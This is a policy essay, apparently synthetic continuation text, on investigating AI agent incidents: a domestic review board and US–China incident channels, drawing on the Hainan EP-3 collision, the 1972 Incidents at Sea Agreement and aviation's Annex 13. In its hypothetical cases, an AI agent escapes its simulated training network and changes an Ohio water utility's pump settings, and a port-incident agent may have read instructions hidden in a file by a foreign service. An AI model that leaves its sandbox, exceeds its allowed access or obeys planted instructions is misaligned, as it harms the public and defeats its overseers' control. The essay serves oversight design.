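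A mixed board would include both intelligence officials and outside experts. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), a draft that Congress never passed, would have given seats to the Pentagon, the NSA, the Justice Department and the FBI, and let the secretary add outsiders for two-year terms. DFRLab suggested combining full-time and part-time members, and keeping the board in DHS at first and considering independence later. In the port case, the NSA's member could quickly find out what the agency knew about the server. But if the FBI had wrongly blamed a foreign state on the second day, its representative would later help review that accusation.

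Wheeler would keep the board out of classified work altogether. This restriction matters less than one might expect in a case that may involve spies, because the causes of the port incident don't depend much on who was behind it. A live password in a test file is a fault whoever was responsible for the incident. If a foreign service had hidden instructions in another file, the agent's transcript would probably show it reading them. The board would need secret intelligence mainly to learn who wrote them, and it could leave that question to the FBI.

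The weakness of Wheeler's design is that someone outside the board decides what is classified. Once analysts had classified their work on the port's logs, a board limited to unclassified material would have almost nothing to read.

The most promising design divides the work in advance. Security agencies contain the incident and look for foreign involvement. The civilian board receives a complete copy of the company's logs on the first day, before anyone adds intelligence to them. A few of the board's investigators hold security clearances, as PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* expected members of the old board would. These investigators can read the secret material and tell their colleagues whether it changes the explanation of the incident.

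Under a written rule, the FBI continues to lead the investigation after a fixed date only if it can cite evidence that a person directed the agent. The board studies the causes whether or not the FBI leads, as the U.S. Code allows the NTSB to do.

In the port case, a 72-hour limit would expire while the analysts were still working, but a long one would tempt the agencies to keep everything until the end. One extension, with written reasons, would probably be enough. The exact date matters less when both sides have had the logs from the beginning. Within days, the board could warn other ports about passwords in test files without mentioning the server, even if the hunt for a foreign agent went on for months.

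This arrangement could still fail. The executive branch grants security clearances, so an administration could stall a board by taking a year to approve its investigators. Agencies could also cut the public version of a report until it explained very little, as the Pentagon did when it removed nearly all the rules of engagement from its report on the Vincennes. The board should therefore write the public version itself and have a legal right to describe in general terms what the agencies made it leave out. METR obtained a modest version of this right from OpenAI, which couldn't remove the description of the review's scope and terms.

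Finding the investigators may be harder than writing the rule. Very few people can read an agent's transcripts well, and AI companies pay them high salaries. One of the House bills introduced with the ROOT CAUSE Act would create a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA from companies, universities and national laboratories. An investigation board could recruit the same way, as long as its recruits didn't investigate their former employers. The board could also practise before its first real case. RAND's exercises already simulate the officials who would decide how to respond, and adding a civilian investigator who asks for a copy of the logs would be an easy way to find out who refuses to provide them.

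## Incidents between states: from the 2001 Hainan collision to the US–China AI channel

An American investigation board could subpoena OpenAI's logs, but it would have no power over a company in Hangzhou. When an AI agent acts across a border, the evidence is usually in two countries, and their governments have to bargain over it. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for such incidents. They had bargained over a military accident in 2001, when China held 24 Americans after the Hainan collision.

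### The Hainan collision

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea, about 70 miles from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission at a military airfield on Hainan, and China held its crew for 11 days.

Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, gave the first detailed American account. He blamed the Chinese fighter, because the faster and more agile aircraft is supposed to keep clear. China's foreign ministry said the EP-3 had suddenly veered into the fighter. The two countries' presidents then took over the dispute, which made it harder for either side to back down.

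| When | Who spoke for the US | Who spoke for China | What was on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 April | Admiral Blair, then President Bush | Foreign ministry | The US wanted its crew and aircraft back; China wanted it to accept full responsibility |
| 3–4 April | Bush and Colin Powell, the secretary of state | President Jiang Zemin and the foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan | China wanted an apology and an end to surveillance flights; Powell offered regret for the pilot's death |
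| 5–11 April | Ambassador Joseph Prueher | Tang and his assistant minister, Zhou Wenzhong | The crew's release in return for a letter |
| From 18 April | A delegation led by a Pentagon official | A delegation led by a foreign ministry official | Talks on the cause, the flights and the aircraft |

In his letter, Prueher said the United States was "very sorry" for the loss to Wang's family and for the EP-3's landing without verbal clearance. He did not apologise for the collision or the surveillance, and he wrote that "the full picture of what transpired is still unclear". Chinese state media translated "very sorry" with a phrase that readers could take as an apology. Each government could therefore tell its public that it had held firm.

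The diplomats secured the release of the 24 crew members by leaving the question of blame to a later meeting. American flights resumed in May, and the United States got the aircraft back in pieces in July. The negotiation worked very well for freeing the crew, but it failed as an investigation because the later meeting never produced an agreed cause.

Military experience contributed to the result alongside the work of civilians. Prueher was a retired admiral who had held Blair's command before him, and he could discuss the flying with some authority.

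### Two navies that met every year

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement shows that serving officers can negotiate too. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. Two Soviet destroyers scraped the USS Walker on successive days in May 1967, and a Soviet bomber crashed the next year after flying low past an American carrier.

The US Navy secretary, John Warner, and the head of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the agreement in Moscow. It forbids ships to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, to launch objects towards them, or to shine searchlights at their bridges. Ships watching others must stay far enough away to avoid the risk of collision. Pilots may not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.

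The agreement also led to a table of special signals, which captains could use without sharing a language. A captain could send a few letters and a number to announce that he was about to launch aircraft, or to ask another ship not to cross ahead of him.

After an incident, the US and Soviet navies exchanged information through their attachés in Washington and Moscow. Their officers also met once a year to review recent incidents and raise complaints about each other's captains. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

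Military control therefore doesn't rule out a negotiated approach. The officers had similar ships to protect, understood the technical details and didn't have to settle the Cold War first. They also worked largely out of public view, which made it easier to admit a mistake but meant outsiders could learn little from their work.

The agreement helped much less when a government wanted a confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over the right to sail through Soviet territorial waters.

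Regular meetings are also no use without agreed rules to apply. The United States and China signed a military maritime consultation agreement in 1998, but it contained no rules for close encounters and did little to prevent or settle the Hainan collision. The two countries didn't adopt such rules until 2014.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The Biden administration tried to discuss AI emergencies with China in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. The two governments agreed later that year to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. They returned to the idea of an emergency channel in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both.

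On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Trump and Xi Jinping approved the idea that week. Bessent kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. Both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China promised it "in November 2026". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". However, the Chinese announcement still used the term "AI".

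Neither announcement defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an agent getting into websites without permission would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare portal breach would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

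It is also unclear who would answer a call on the channel. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, which is part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Neither government has publicly named an agency to staff the channel. That could matter a good deal in a crisis. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

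Putting economic officials in charge helps because they are used to trading concessions and don't have to treat each other as enemies. But the Treasury isn't neutral about AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote a November rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. A Chinese official deciding whether to disclose an embarrassing accident may reasonably wonder whether the US will cite it in the next chip rule.

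Chinese negotiators seem to want detailed terms. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television. The commentary cites a person involved in the talks and lists what the November exchange could settle: which behaviour counts as a severe loss of control, which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what it has to share, and what happens if it doesn't.

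It is hard to establish whether that exchange took place. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the formal AI dialogue would follow on 27 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have published a result of that dialogue. The leaders' conversation may count as the exchange the United States had promised by November, but it did not publicly settle any point on China's list.

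### Why an AI incident is harder to settle

Both governments knew within hours whose aircraft had collided at Hainan, but the victim of a break-in by an AI agent may see only a rented server in a third country. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack.

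The government being called may not know about the incident either. A hotline between Washington and Canberra would not have helped with the Medicare breach until OpenAI reported it. Triolo therefore argues that the United States and China first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. Even then, they would have to decide who places the call when an incident involves an American company running a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a server in Singapore.

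The most awkward part for a government is proving that an incident was an accident. It has to show what the agent was told to do, and the best evidence is the developer's logs, which may reveal how the model works and how it breaks into systems. The EP-3 incident carried a similar risk of exposing secrets. China had the aircraft for three months, and a US damage assessment that The Intercept published in 2017 found that the crew hadn't managed to destroy all the secret material on board.

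A government could also use this excuse dishonestly, by letting an agent test another country's defences and expressing regret afterwards. Accepting every such excuse invites more attacks, but rejecting them all could lead to retaliation for a real accident.

### A water utility loses pressure

Suppose a company in Hangzhou is training an agent to run pumps more cheaply. The agent is supposed to work on a simulated network, but it gets onto the internet and into an Ohio water utility's control system, where it applies its own pump settings. Some 60,000 homes lose pressure for nine hours, and a hospital postpones operations. The commands reach the utility through Singapore. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had positioned themselves inside American water and energy systems, so it would be reasonable to suspect Beijing.

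In a response run by intelligence agencies, the NSA searches what it already collects on the server and the company, and warns other utilities. In China the security services would probably take the company's logs. In a joint technical inquiry, engineers from both countries compare records. This is roughly what each party would have to disclose in the first 72 hours:

| Party | Response run by intelligence agencies | Joint technical inquiry |
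|---|---|---|
| Ohio utility | All its logs, to American agencies only | Times, addresses and some of the commands, to the Chinese team |
| Hangzhou company | Its logs, to Chinese agencies only | The agent's instructions and its transcript for those hours, to the American team |
| US government | At most an accusation, without its sources | What it has asked China to stop and to preserve |
| Chinese government | At most a denial | The company's name, and confirmation that the agent is off |

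The intelligence agencies' approach protects secrets much better, and it is the right one if China ordered the attack. But if China didn't, this approach gives Washington no way to check Beijing's denial.

A joint inquiry could test the Chinese explanation without seeing the model. The American team would hold back half of the commands that the pumps received. If the company's transcript contained the withheld commands at the right times, it would probably be genuine. On the first day, the company could also hand over a digital fingerprint of all its logs, a short code calculated from the files that would expose any later editing without revealing their contents.

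A matching transcript shows what the agent did, but the company could have left out a file containing a secret instruction. If the attack was deliberate, the attackers would also learn from the commands the Americans shared which of their actions the utility had noticed. The NSA would therefore keep looking for signs of an order from Beijing, whatever the engineers found.

The two responses can run at the same time as long as someone other than the NSA speaks to China. The first message could go out within an hour. It only needs to give the address, ask China to stop the traffic and keep the logs, and say that the US hasn't concluded that China ordered it. After the Hainan collision, the public accusations came first, and the diplomats spent the next ten days working around them.

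### An international investigator

Several proposals would hand such cases to a neutral body, but none of the proposed bodies exists. In 2017 Microsoft called for an independent organisation that would investigate cyber-attacks by states and publish the evidence. The same year, RAND proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of outside experts, with no government representatives. For AI, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify whether countries, rather than individual companies, meet international standards. It would resemble ICAO, the UN aviation agency, and would audit more than investigate.

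Governments have several reasons to object. Few intelligence services would give an international staff their secret evidence about who ordered an attack. An investigator also needs the consent of the country that holds the logs, much as ICAO depended on what the Americans chose to provide about the Vincennes. Political support is also weak. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), but that general preference does not mean China would admit UN inspectors to its laboratories.

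These objections weigh most against a permanent world body, and aviation investigates accidents without one. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, sets out which country leads the investigation of an international accident and which others may take part. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads. The countries where it was registered, designed or built, and the country of its operator, can each send a representative, with advisers from the companies involved, to examine the wreckage and see the evidence. The stated purpose is to prevent accidents without assigning blame. The leading country should send a preliminary report within 30 days.

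Under this rule, the United States would lead the investigation of the pump agent, with a Chinese representative and the company's engineers taking part. But the logs would be in China, so an AI version of the rule would have to require the developer's country to preserve and share them. It would also have to set out how to handle incidents involving spies and soldiers, since the Chicago Convention doesn't cover military aircraft and so didn't apply to the EP-3.

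The United States and China have already worked together under Annex 13. When a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in Guangxi in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board, China led the investigation and the NTSB sent a representative. The NTSB's laboratory in Washington helped download the cockpit voice recorder, even though relations between the two countries were poor at the time. But in 2025 China's aviation regulator refused to release its findings, saying this could endanger national security and social stability. Annex 13 also restricts what the other participants may disclose without the leading country's consent. An AI agreement could let each country publish its own technical findings after a fixed period, so that one government couldn't stop the results from reaching engineers in other countries.
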